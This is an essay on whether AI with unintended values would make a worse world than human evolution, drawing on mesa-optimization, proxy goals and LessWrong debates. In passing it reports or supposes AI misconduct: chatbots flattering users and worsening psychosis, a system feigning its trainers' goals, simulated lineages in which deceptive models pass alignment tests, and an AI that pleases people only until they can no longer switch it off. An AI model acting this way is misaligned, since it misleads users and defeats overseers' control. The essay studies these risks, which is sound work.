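# Would AI with unintended values make a worse world than human evolution did?

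## What is being compared

Natural selection had no aim, and it produced creatures who care about love, fairness and art. AI companies do have aims, but they make their systems by training, which does not let them write values in directly, and many researchers expect the systems to end up with values that nobody picked. Would such systems make a worse world than human beings have made, or would go on to make? Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, has long held that the result would be worth almost nothing. In 2022 David Udell wrote a post on the online forum LessWrong about why Yudkowsky was so sure, and a reader put a question to it. Evolution is not itself interesting, yet it created something interesting, so why should machine learning be unable to do the same? ("Interesting", in that exchange, meant valuable by human lights, if only slightly.)

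### Selection and training

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when they leave more copies of themselves, without foresight or purpose. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares use squirrels as their example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the site If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to their book on superintelligence. Some ancestral squirrels had a slight urge to hide nuts. Slightly more of them survived the winter and mated in spring, their young inherited the urge, and over many generations it spread and grew stronger. The squirrels did not need to understand winter for this to happen. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a handful of studies in which squirrels failed to recover 70 percent or more of their nuts, apparently because they forgot where they had put them.

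Genetic fitness, or inclusive genetic fitness, is how well an organism's genes spread, counting the copies that relatives carry. A pup carries half of its mother's genes and, on average, a quarter of its aunt's. So an animal that has no young but saves four of her full sister's pups from starving has the same fitness as one that raises two of her own. Biologists use fitness as a measure, and no animal need have it as a goal. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes how people would behave if it were their only goal. Women past childbearing age would look after their grandchildren until illness made them a net burden on the family, and would then kill themselves.

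The basic tool for training AI is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numerical settings in the direction that improves its score. A toy network with one setting, w, multiplies any number it receives by w. The trainer wants it to output 6 when it receives 2. With w at 1 it outputs 2, which is off by 4, for a squared error of 16. The slope of the squared error is then −16, meaning that a higher w would reduce the error. Gradient descent moves w against the slope by a small fraction of the slope's size, say one twentieth, so w rises from 1 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the squared error 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28, and after enough steps it settles very near 3, a value no programmer typed in. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has billions of such settings, and the people who train it cannot simply read off what it has learned from them.

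In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. Suppose a chatbot sometimes criticises a user's poem honestly and sometimes praises it, and users press the thumbs-up button more often after praise. Training then makes praise more common, whether or not the poem deserves it. Yudkowsky and Soares think something like this gave recent chatbots a basic impulse to flatter, much as selection gave squirrels an impulse to hoard. They connect this impulse with cases in which chatbots made a user's psychosis worse. They infer the impulse from how the chatbots behave, so they describe it tentatively.

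Writers on AI risk describe hoarding and flattery as proxies, which are things a mind comes to want because they were correlated with what selection or training rewarded.

### What "unintentional" can mean

The phrase "unintentionally created AI" covers at least three situations, and arguments that suit one of them often fail for another.

"AI with unintended values" can include a goal-directed system that nobody set out to build. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk", a danger of human extinction or some equally permanent loss), then lists the gaps she sees in it. One of the usual reasons she gives for expecting AI systems with goals is that training may produce them even when the trainers weren't trying to. For example, a firm might want only a good traffic forecast and get a system that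 plans. Grace also describes the opposite possibility, in which training never produces a goal-directed system unintentionally.

More often, the phrase means a system that people built on purpose but that acquired "unintended values", which are goals or preferences its makers did not choose. This report mainly uses that sense. The makers choose how to score the system in training, but the score does not determine its goals, because different goals can earn the same score. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that "do what is really helpful" and "do what makes people say you were helpful" fit the same training examples equally well, so a trainer cannot tell from high scores which of the two the system has learned. That is why they compare developers to natural selection and not to engineers.

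Unintended values may differ only slightly from the intended ones. Grace distinguishes the small mismatch that comes from training on a finite number of examples from a much worse case, in which a system understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its trainers want. Its actual goals, Grace writes, "could be just about anything".

The word can also apply to a line of systems that competition shapes and nobody directs. Developers copy some models, modify others and drop the rest, and over the years new models come to resemble the most-copied ones. The best-known argument of this type comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who holds that AI systems will undergo natural selection and that it will give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources like those of evolved animals. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich,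 responds to his argument.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out general conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. These conditions can also apply to things that aren't alive. They don't specify why some variants leave more offspring, so the cause could be a hard winter or a farmer's choices. Boudry, in a forum post about the paper, also titled *The Selfish Machine*, treats this cause as the most important difference between biological and AI evolution. His model for guided evolution is domestication, in which a breeder controls reproduction and keeps the variants that serve the breeder. Competition among AI systems is therefore "unintentional" only to the extent that nobody controls it as a breeder would.

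Researchers have begun to model such lineages. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats training data, design features and fine-tuning objectives as the genes that models pass on. In most of its simulations, the tests for alignment (roughly, for whether a model does what people want) ended up favouring deceptive models that scored well but had little true value. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) contains a mathematical model in which an AI lineage leaves fewer copies if it serves humans. Selection favours full alignment if the extra reward an aligned system can expect at least makes up for this loss, but never does so if humans cannot direct their rewards to the aligned systems. Both results follow from assumptions about tests, rewards and lost copies, not from observations of real models.

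### What "the world human evolution produced" can mean

The other side of the comparison is equally ambiguous. A writer may mean the world so far, including its music and friendships as well as its slave ships, famines and factory farms, or may mean the human-led future, steered by humans or by AI that does what humans would want on reflection. Hopes for that future far exceed anything in history so far.

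If an AI filled a thousand planets with contented minds who never told a joke or made a friend, a reasonable person could rank the result above human history to date but far below what humans might do with the same planets. Two people who disagree about whether the AI "did worse than evolution" may just be using different baselines.

Another comparison is with what an average evolved species would do. Philosophers use evolved aliens, hypothetical intelligent species that natural selection produced elsewhere, as a middle case between humans and AI. Humans are only one example of what natural selection can produce. Judging natural selection by humans alone assumes that they are typical, but other intelligent species could be much kinder or crueller.

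Another standard in the debate, easily confused with these, is that of natural selection itself. The forum post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges the outcome by the number of copies of human genes, which human intelligence enormously increased. It adds that if intelligent species commonly broke away from genetic fitness with disastrous results, there should be traces, such as clever dinosaurs that suddenly died out or the ruins of elephant cities. Ruins as old as the dinosaurs might not have survived, however. In any case, the number of copies doesn't show whether the creatures carrying them live well or treat one another decently. A person can accept the post's claim and still think that natural selection gave a terrible result, or that AI would.

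### Two arguments

The question put to Udell has an argument behind it, the parity argument, which runs as follows.

1. Natural selection is blind. It has no aim and no foresight.
2. It produced human beings, and their values have made a good world, or at any rate one worth having.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in whatever respects made that possible.
4. A kind of process that gave a good result once may do so again.
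5. So the fact that nobody chose an AI's values is no reason to expect a worse world from it.

If "may" in the premise means only that a good result is possible, the premise is easy to accept, and it is enough to challenge the view that a worthless future is almost certain. But the conclusion follows only if AI is about as likely as natural selection was to produce a good result, and if that result would be about as good.

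People on the parity side also offer an explanation for why so many others find their conclusion absurd. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that low estimates of an AI-run future often come from a stereotype. People picture a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, or some other mind with alien or random preferences, and naturally put the value of its future near zero. The post relies partly on a Twitter poll, which is thin evidence for why people give low estimates and doesn't show whether those estimates are right.

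The pessimistic argument starts from the same event.

1. A blind process that rewards one thing produces minds that want other things, namely proxies for it.
2. AI training is such a process, so AI systems will also end up with proxies.
3. Of all the values a mind could have, most would lead to a future worth little or nothing to human beings.
4. A powerful enough AI would act on whatever values it got, and humans could not stop it.
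5. So an AI with unintended values would probably bring about a future about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.

The comparison with an empty universe comes from Grace's outline of the risk case. Saying that a future would be as bad as an empty universe is a stronger claim than saying it would be worse than the world so far, because a future could be a great disappointment and still be better than nothing at all.

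Pessimists accept that the human accident turned out well. Yudkowsky and Soares describe human desires, including love and friendship, as brittle proxies of proxies, and consider them no less precious for it. They think people should celebrate that creatures who cherish love arose through the clumsiness of evolution. But they do not expect the same luck again, and think an AI's proxies would be "pale shadows" of anything worth having. The two arguments differ on why human proxies should be precious and an AI's worthless.

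Both arguments also depend on training being like natural selection. The parity side expects training to have a good result because evolution did, and the pessimists expect it to miss its target because evolution did. Large differences between the two processes would therefore weaken both arguments.

| Claim | Who relies on it | Where it comes under test |
|---|---|---|
| Blind processes miss their target | Pessimists | Humans do not pursue what natural selection rewarded |
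| The human result was good | Parity side | Whose values judge the two worlds |
| Most possible values are worthless to humans, near misses perhaps included | Pessimists | How much is lost when values differ slightly |
| A good result may come again | Parity side | Whether kindness would arise a second time |
| Training a system is like natural selection | Both | How AI training differs from natural selection |
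| Competition shapes lines of AI systems and nobody directs it | Both, for AI in the third sense | Competition and breeding among AI systems |
| The AI future would be worse, or no worse, than the human one | Both, as their conclusion | Which future would be better, and by what standard |

The table omits the premise about power because the history of evolution does little to settle it. Pessimists usually imagine an AI that always does whatever best serves one fixed set of preferences. Grace agrees that many such sets would give the AI a reason to control nearly everything. Someone who wants all things to be red and someone who wants all things to be cubes could in principle both be satisfied with red cubes, but they would compete once there was too little energy for both projects. But she doubts that useful AI must be like this. She imagines a range of machines, from an ordinary thermostat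 to one that builds a mining empire to pay for keeping a room at 68 degrees. She thinks buyers would mostly want something well short of that extreme.

Grace also questions whether the cleverer party always wins, noting that elephants do not rule gnats. If she is right about either point, an AI could have values that are worthless to us but never be able to remake the world to fit them. She wrote in August 2022, and her examples of AI in demand were systems that turned a prompt into text or a picture. Her guess about what buyers want is therefore more dated than her distinction between having a goal and pursuing it at any cost, which does not depend on when she wrote.

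## Humans do not pursue what natural selection rewarded

The pessimistic argument starts from the claim that natural selection rewarded genetic fitness, but people came to want other things. In the ancestral environment, the conditions in which most human evolution took place, sweet food was usually nourishing, and well-nourished people left more descendants. Sex often led to children, and high status brought mates and allies. People came to want sweetness, sex and status for their own sake. The environment has since changed, and people can now use diet drinks to get sweetness without the calories and condoms to have sex without having children. Most people who use these products know that they are avoiding calories or pregnancy. According to the argument, an AI trained for one thing may likewise come to want another, and its makers may not find out until its circumstances change.

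### Why selection produced proxies

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explained why selection did not produce animals that care about fitness. A squirrel's urge to hide nuts was useful by itself. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to spread its genes would need a concept of winter, a concept of offspring, knowledge of how stored food connects the two, and the ability to reason about them. Each of these uses energy and brings little benefit without the others. Selection favours a trait only for what it does for its carriers now, so it cannot assemble the parts of a planner in advance, and the first preference that works spreads instead.

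The preference also has to work quickly. In Yudkowsky's example, an animal eats sugary food in the fall and turns it into fat, lives off the fat through the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. No animal could learn to look for apples by waiting to see how many young it had the following year. But an apple tastes good at once, so the brain only has to work out how to get more apples. Rewards for building nests, helping siblings and scaring off competitors evolved the same way.

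Early humans could not have aimed at fitness because they had no concept of it. The theory of natural selection is less than two centuries old, and biologists worked out inclusive fitness only in the twentieth century. By the time human brains could plan, they already had rewards for things such as food and sex, and people planned how to get more of those rewards. A programmer adding planning to the brain might have replaced the old rewards with the single goal of reproduction and treated food and sex as means to it. But selection makes small changes to what already exists, and attaching a planner to the existing rewards was a far smaller change than replacing them.

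Yudkowsky accepts that a creature with fitness as its only goal is possible in principle. People sometimes object that it would starve without hunger, but it would eat because it would know that starving animals have no young. He suggests that selection might produce such a creature in another billion years, if intelligent creatures let it continue that long. But the creature would have to be right about what leads to reproduction. Biologists have understood some of the causes, such as costly signalling (proving one's quality by a display that weaker rivals cannot manage), for a century at most.

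In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) add that selection would favour proxies even in a creature that understood genetic fitness, because pursuing a proxy takes less reasoning. They imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child born with a dislike of pain, as a result of selection, can skip that step and think only about how to avoid getting hurt. Proxies save more reasoning in more complicated environments, so Hubinger and colleagues suspect that complex training environments will push AI systems towards proxies too.

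Proxies can also mislead an animal. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies of beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water. The beavers ignored visible leaks that experimenters had silenced. Leaking dams on ordinary rivers make noise, so responding to the noise was enough.

Human desires are "brittle" in the same sense. Sweetness was a sign of nutrition, and nutrition contributed to fitness. This worked as long as fruit and honey were about the sweetest things anyone could find. Now the foods that taste best are unhealthy, and someone who ate nothing else would find it harder to attract a mate and have children. But people sometimes eat what they know is good for them despite their cravings, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote.

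### The same argument for trained systems

Hubinger and colleagues turned the comparison into definitions that apply to AI. An optimizer, in their sense, is a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the cap does no searching. The person who designed it did. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches through a network's possible settings. The network that comes out of training might be one as well, if it predicts the results of several plans and chooses among them. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, after a Greek word for "below". The base objective is the score that training improves, and the mesa-objective is whatever the network itself searches for. On the simplifying assumption that the network pursues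 its own objective perfectly, the two are related as follows:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's settings, π for a way of behaving and E for an average over situations. In the lower line, a network with settings θ behaves in the way, π_θ, that best serves its own objective, O_mesa. In the upper line, training picks the settings, θ*, whose behaviour scores best on the base objective, O_base. The upper line does not include O_mesa, so networks with different goals can get the same score. The two lines also roughly describe human evolution if genes replace settings, fitness replaces O_base and a person's desires replace O_mesa.

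Their simplest illustration is a maze in which every door happens to be red. The system gets 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A system that pursues doors and a system that pursues red things will behave identically and earn the same points. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, the first system goes to a door and the second goes to a red object. The second system is still just as good at getting through mazes, but it now uses that skill for something nobody intended.

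Adding a few blue doors to the maze training data would help prevent this, but another of their examples is harder to fix. In it, a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the base objective rewards the light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But a system whose goal is light and a system whose goal is pressing buttons will both press as often as they can, so selection on behaviour cannot separate them.

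Greater knowledge can also make a proxy fail. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of matter in existence, and which cleans because it mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It would stop being useful as soon as it learned that the dirt still exists, even if nothing in the house had changed. Contraception is a partly similar case, since people had to learn how conception works before they could prevent it reliably.

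Hubinger and colleagues give the evolutionary example a modest role in their paper. In a footnote, they call it "an evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny, and to some extent an existence proof, which shows that something can happen but not how often. A commenter under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* similarly writes that nearly everyone agrees a trained system could want what its training rewarded but will not necessarily do so. The dispute is about how likely it is to fail catastrophically if nobody takes special care. The commenter guesses about 50 percent for the kind of AI they expect, but does not base this on evolution, which they consider too unlike AI training to be much help in estimating the number.

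### Whether fitness was ever a target

The argument so far treats fitness as what selection rewarded, and there is a serious objection to that. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 50 pale and 50 dark ones. She lets 40 of the pale moths and 10 of the dark ones breed, and each of these leaves 10 young of its own colour. The pale moths increase from 50 to 400, a fitness of 8, and the dark moths from 50 to 100, a fitness of 2. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths. It would be odd to say that she was breeding for fitness, because whichever colour she favoured would have had the higher fitness.

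Nature has no breeder, and what selection favours keeps changing. When soot from English factories blackened the trees where peppered moths rest, birds ate the pale moths that now stood out, and dark moths became the majority. When the air became cleaner, pale moths returned. On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time and was never a target. Selection favoured particular traits in humans, such as enjoying sex, wanting children and protecting them, and people still have all of these.

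People limited their families long before modern contraceptives, and in some foraging societies parents killed or abandoned newborns they could not support. The wish for children has always competed with other wishes, so contraception did not suddenly separate sex from having children. If people have kept their evolved desires through farming, cities and computers, then an AI that developers train steadily toward one goal might keep that goal too, perhaps even more reliably, since its training would not keep changing direction.

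Much of the biology here is agreed on. Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* defends the claim that humans do not pursue what natural selection rewarded. In support, a commenter recalls that in the late 1980s the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the idea that animals make decisions by maximizing fitness. They proposed instead that animals have many specific adaptations, which respond to food, mates, territory and kin because these used to go along with fitness.

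The objection is right about the wording, but it weakens the argument less than it seems to. Dark moths survived better in sooty woods and pale ones in clean woods, so a moth that could match the bark would have done well in both. So it is reasonable to say that selection consistently favoured whatever led to survival and reproduction, even though the colour that led to them changed. The argument about proxies also works without a single target, because it requires only a desire that had a certain effect in one environment and lacks it in another. The desire for sweetness meets that requirement whether or not anyone calls fitness a target.

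People can also keep their old desires and behave in new ways. How they act on curiosity, fear of death and concern for others depends on what they know. For most of history they treated disease with prayers and herbs. Then they learned to vaccinate, and in less than two centuries smallpox was gone. An AI could change its behaviour just as abruptly without changing what it wants. It might please people while they could switch it off and stop when they no longer could, having wanted something else from the start.

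Steady training does not guarantee steady values. The rule in the maze never changed, and it still failed to distinguish doors from red things. The objection does still apply to the size of the mismatch. The human case is good evidence that an AI's behaviour may drift from what its developers intended, but poor evidence that it will drift until nothing they would recognise remains, since modern readers can still understand what the characters in Homer want and why.

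### Whether humans count as a success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell says it doesn't matter whether individual people care about fitness, as long as the species scores well. He puts humans above 10,000 on a scale where an ordinary great ape species scores 1. That is plausible as a head count, since there are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He thinks human psychology has several overlapping safeguards for reproduction. People enjoy sex and love their children, and some consciously want a long line of descendants, as old noble families did. Any of these can fail in a given person. If they all began to fail too often, the genes of people who did want large families would become more common.

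A critic in the post's comments replies that Cannell uses the wrong measure of success, because selection increases a gene's share of the population, not its total number of copies. For example, gene A might give its carriers slightly more young than their neighbours, while every copy slightly lowers the fertility of the whole species. Gene B might give its carriers slightly fewer young, while every copy slightly raises everyone's fertility. Carriers of A always out-reproduce their neighbours, so A spreads even if the species dies out as a result. B disappears, though it would have produced more copies in total. The example assumes that the environment can support only a fixed number of animals, but most species reach that limit fairly soon.

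Cannell answers that measuring a gene's success by its share of the population also has absurd results, since a gene that reduced a population from a million to ten while its share rose to 100 percent would get the highest possible score. He also thinks that selection between groups and species works against such genes. The critic replies that the vast majority of selection happens within species. The critic gives the better account of how genes spread, but that doesn't show that a high total is meaningless.

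If success means increasing a gene's share of the population, people often do badly on purpose. Cannell and the critic continued their argument in an October 2023 written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* The critic points out that people knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes. For example, a man could donate sperm to every clinic that would take it, but few men try. In the comment thread *I disagree humans don't optimize IGF* (IGF is inclusive genetic fitness), one commenter defends small families because children from bad homes seem less likely to have children of their own, so two well-raised children might lead to more descendants than ten neglected ones. That could explain why many parents stop at two, but not why so few men want to be donors, since other people raise a donor's children. According to another comment in the thread, real fitness-maximizers would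 use medical technology to try to have hundreds of thousands of children.

*Evolutionary Success* (2023) argues that a species can succeed by one standard and not by another. A commenter under Cannell's post prefers total body mass, which puts cattle ahead of people. By duration, humans trail *Homo erectus* and its close relatives, which thrived for almost two million years. A book review, *Hugh Desmond and Grant Ramsey, Human Success*, estimates that our species needs more than a million and a half years to catch up.

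Cannell could accept most of this, because he counts the human case as a failure only if it ends in something like extinction, and so far it has not. This is enough to refute the view that a mismatch in values always ruins the outcome, but it is less reassuring about AI than it sounds. Human genes spread because people wanted food, sex and children, all of which have so far required living bodies with genes in them. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell is asked to imagine a single superintelligent AI that cares about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. Many people do not care about that at all. If the AI were like those people, humans would do well only as long as its other pursuits happened to need them.

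### Descendants without genes

Cannell's evidence also stops at the present day. *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* asks how likely it is that human drives serve fitness only in environments similar enough to the ancestral one. Current birth rates don't settle this. A commenter under Cannell's post puts world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable, and expects groups that have many children to replace groups that have few. The reply is that culture and technology may now change too fast for natural selection to correct anything.

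People might eventually replace their genes, perhaps by copying their minds into computers. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks whether parents whose children were about to move into computers would protest that this destroyed almost everything of value. He expects they would still love their children. He also imagines a trade in which you die now and something uses your atoms to spread your genes as efficiently as possible. A being that cared only about fitness would welcome this trade, but he expects most people to find it abhorrent.

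It is less clear whether a society of uploaded people would fail by the standard of natural selection. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* holds that fitness is the spread of traits, whatever encodes them, so a digital child with her mother's temper would still count. Cannell suggests that the information in DNA might survive on computers and multiply there enormously. But a commenter under his post points out that human history so far fits both a process that rewarded only copies of literal DNA molecules and one that also rewarded accurate simulations of them. The two standards give different results only when somebody moves into a computer. Mass uploading would score zero by the first and could score very high by the second.

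Counting traits instead of molecules only partly helps Cannell's argument. Parents willing to give up their children's DNA might also want them to be healthier and cleverer, and after enough such improvements the descendants might have few of their ancestors' traits. The parents would probably love them anyway, as adoptive parents love children who inherited nothing from them.

Cannell objects that a prediction is not evidence, and that citing the future loss of genes to prove that alignment fails is circular. He is right about predictions, but Soares's thought experiments depend on what people would choose today. They suggest that people care very little about their genes as such, whatever happens to those genes later.

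### From different values to a worse world

Soares hopes nobody disputes that humans regularly trade fitness for other things. He considers it more controversial to claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, and he argues for that separately. An AI that cared about friendship and art alongside some alien goals might seem acceptable in training. But the best outcome by any set of goals often lies at an extreme, where goals that favor similar outcomes in ordinary situations can favor very different ones. So the differences between the AI's values and ours would probably grow when it began to pursue its goals in earnest. This may be right, but the mismatch between human desires and fitness is not enough to establish that powerful optimization magnifies small differences in values.

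Taken alone, the human case could suggest that unintended values make a better world. If selection had produced minds that wanted exactly what it rewarded, people would value everything else only as a means to more copies of their genes. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky mentions *The Mote in God's Eye*, a novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle about an intelligent species that gradually became like this, with each member obsessed with outreproducing the others. He is glad this has not happened on Earth, but notes that he is judging as a human. If AI ended up with unintended values, the people judging the result would be those whose goals the training had failed to pass on.

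Whether a mismatch makes the world worse depends on what the training rewarded and what the system came to want instead. If a chatbot is meant to help people but learns to flatter them, they get praise when they might have had help. But if a company trains a chatbot to keep people online for as long as possible and it comes to want interesting conversation, they may be better off than the company intended. To conclude that unintended values would make the world worse, a pessimist also has to show that the developers' target was good and that the values the AI learned instead would lose most of what was good about it.

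## Whose values judge the two worlds

People who call the result of natural selection good are part of that result, and they judge a world shaped by human values according to those same values. With AI, they are the makers instead, and they have to judge a world that another creature's values would shape. The parity argument treats these two judgements as if they measured the same thing.

Suppose everyone in a town furnishes a house to their own taste and then rates it out of ten. Nearly every house gets a high rating, including some that a visitor would hate to live in, so she can learn very little from the ratings about whether she would like the next house.

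A fair comparison would use the same kind of judge for both worlds. If each creature judges its own world, humans approve of theirs, the AI approves of its own, and neither world is judged worse. If each maker judges what it made, humans can judge the AI's world, but natural selection cannot judge ours. An imaginary judge who cared only about copies of genes could stand in for it, and would approve of there being eight billion people but not of how few men donate sperm. Pessimists let humans judge both worlds, which favors the human world because human values helped shape it.

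### A miracle by human standards

Yudkowsky wrote about this circle in *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008), a dialogue between someone who marvels that natural selection produced love and someone who finds nothing odd in it. The second speaker has an explanation for each case. Mothers love their children because children carry their genes, and they love adopted children too because selection made them feel love rather than calculate genetic benefit. Friendship helps hunter-gatherers who deal with one another repeatedly, and a person with many true friends is more formidable than one with many fair-weather allies. The speaker accounts even for Gandhi by saying that people argue about what ought to be done, and that feelings of fairness and empathy, together with a liking for simple principles, can lead them to a rule against hurting anyone at all.

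The first speaker is still amazed that natural selection produced creatures nicer than itself. Under selection, elephants starve when they run out of teeth and nothing numbs a dying gazelle's pain, so a creature that feels even one twinge of pity is already nicer than the process that made it. The second speaker replies that "nicer" is a human measure. Selection gave people minds that prize life and happiness, and people then marvelled that it had done so. This would be a coincidence only if a judge with no evolved preferences, "a ghost of perfect emptiness", also valued those things, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect that it would. The first speaker then calls love a moral miracle, and the second agrees, but only by the standards of the morality that evolution produced.

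It is hard to judge human values without relying on other human values, even when trying to. One commenter under the dialogue suspects that our culture is biased in favour of love, and lists broken hearts, divorces and the demands people make on those who love them. These complaints are fair, but they depend on the views that suffering is bad and that being left alone has value, which are human values too.

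Our approval of what evolution produced isn't evidence that blind processes usually give good results, though love is worth no less to the people who feel it. If selection had produced creatures who valued silence and strict rank, they would also have thought things had turned out very well. If a species has a 95 percent chance of approving of itself whether blind processes usually give good results or terrible ones, then learning that it approves of itself shouldn't change how likely we think either is.

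Humans do not automatically approve of themselves. People condemn slavery and war, and some condemn the drives that selection gave them. A species might have evolved to loathe its own existence, so it is mildly good news that ours mostly does not. But a species that approves of itself can still be terrible for everyone else.

Nick Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that the long rise from simple replicators to thinking creatures doesn't support the view that evolution tends towards good things, because people would see the same history if that view were false. Even if intelligence arose on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about it would be living on that planet. Bostrom thinks getting around this problem would take a much closer study of evolutionary history. He adds that even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable, that would not be a strong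 reason to expect the good trend to continue.

### The second bullet

Quintin Pope drew a more hopeful lesson from human origins. In *Question*, a 2022 answer in a LessWrong thread about people's most significant changes of mind in the past year, he wrote that he had become much more optimistic about AI within two weeks. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP in 2023, introduced him as one of the leading researchers behind shard theory, which focuses on what AI training has in common with how a person learns during a lifetime.

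Pope starts from the mismatch between genetic fitness and what people want, which usually makes writers on AI more worried. He calls it an inner alignment failure, and he sees another in each person, since most people do not want to spend their lives stimulating their brains' reward circuits. Because no other creature has human values, he argues, inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe that has ever generated them, and researchers might ask which kind of failure would lead to values compatible with ours. Pope apologises for being slightly sarcastic and says he still takes the usual concerns seriously. Another LessWrong text, *How are the following for "new, intuitively compelling insights"?*, proposes a default research approach based on the same reasoning. It challenges the assumptions that human values form by a complex process and that developers should try to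 avoid inner alignment failures.

A reader of Pope's answer was suspicious of its starting point because nobody had chosen human values as a target in advance, so the failure that produced them had not hit a target. The reader wrote, "If a gun can fire one bullet, I'll expect it can fire a second," but saw no reason to expect the second bullet to hit the first.

Human evolution seems to have turned out well only because we judge it by the values it gave us. The parity argument therefore can't assume that a process that once produced our values would produce them again.

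Alex Turner, who had also written drafts on Pope's theory, agreed that evolution would usually produce values unlike human ones. He thought the more interesting process was the one that forms new values in each childhood, through the child's experience and the reward circuits evolution gave people. This process has happened billions of times with fairly similar results, since children in Lagos and Lima both grow up wanting friends and respect. But all of those children have human brains and bodies and live among humans, so their similarity doesn't show what values an AI would develop.

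Turner and Pope wanted a detailed theory of how human values form, so that developers could build the essential part of that process into an AI rather than rerun evolution and hope. On Pope's account, values are compromises among many fairly simple brain circuits that steer a person toward different things. The circuits that deal with dogs exist because a person has met dogs, and they steer that person toward a future in which there are still dogs to think about. That would explain why people want a varied future that keeps much of the present, and would object to an AI that replaced everything with something more efficient.

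Joe Collman, arguing on the other side of the *Question* thread, doubted that variety was the difficulty. He argued that most complicated sets of preferences lead to complicated worlds, but people care about only a tiny proportion of the possible patterns. A world full of the other patterns could be fascinating to study but worth almost nothing to live in. He also pointed out that if a humanlike process worked on some new kind of creature, the creatures would presumably learn to care about one another and not about humans, who might, with a great deal of luck, be their pets.

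### An illustration with vectors

Collman wondered about running a toy evolutionary environment twice and checking how much the creatures from the first run approved of the world in the second, but he could not see how to make it work. A cruder model leaves out the evolution and keeps only the approval ratings. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how human or AI values compare.

List n features that a world can have more or less of, such as music, friendship, rank or silence. A species' values are a vector w with one entry for each feature, positive if the species likes the feature and negative if it dislikes it. The squares of the entries add up to 1, which makes w a unit vector. A second unit vector, x, describes a world. Fixing its length stands for limited resources, since more of one feature leaves less room for others. To get the species' rating of the world, multiply the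 vectors entry by entry and add up the results:

rating = w · x

The rating is never above 1 and reaches 1 only when x = w. A species that can shape its world as it likes therefore builds x = w and rates it 1. An empty world, with zeros everywhere, is rated 0.

Suppose two species have values w1 and w2. Each gives its own world a score of 1 and the other's world a score of w1 · w2. With two features and values of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), each gives the other's world a score of 0.96. If the second species has values of (0.6, −0.8) instead, each gives the other's world a score of 0, the same as an empty world.

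For directions picked at random, the average of w1 · w2 is 0, because a positive value is as likely as the matching negative one. To find the spread, we can rotate the axes so that w1 is (1, 0, 0, …), which makes the rating equal to the first entry of w2. The squares of the n entries of w2 add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and the typical size of an entry is 1/√n, or 0.1 with 100 features. About 95 percent of random strangers would build worlds that the first species rated between −0.2 and 0.2, and half would build worlds that it rated below 0, meaning worse than nothing.

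Each of those strangers would give its own world a 1, so in the model, a species' approval of its own world is evidence only that it got what it wanted.

The result changes if the two species have something in common. Let half of each vector's squared length lie along a shared direction u, and let the other half point along random directions, r1 and r2, at right angles to u:

w1 = √0.5 u + √0.5 r1

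w2 = √0.5 u + √0.5 r2

w1 · w2 = 0.5 + 0.5 (r1 · r2)

The last term averages 0, so each species scores the other's world at about 0.5, with a spread of only 0.05 for 100 features. If the shared part were 90 percent of the squared length, the average would be 0.9. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the shared part, which can't be derived from the model because it depends on where kindness and other shared values come from. The score also depends on whether small differences do more damage than they do in this model, where a near miss lowers the score only slightly.

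Turner imagines a version of you who grew up with the rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. If you give fluffy animals a weight of 0.3 and spiders −0.1, swapping the weights lowers your rating of that version's world from 1 to 0.84 (1 − 0.4²). Turner expects that the two of you would get along and could leave one part of the galaxy to bunnies and another to spiders.

Collman's worry about creatures that care only for their own kind can also be represented, by treating "humans flourish" and "AIs flourish" as separate features. A species that cares only about the first and one that cares only about the second are equally loving, in a sense, but they give each other's worlds 0. If both value somebody flourishing, no matter who, they give each other's worlds 1. So two species with similar psychology can agree completely or not at all.

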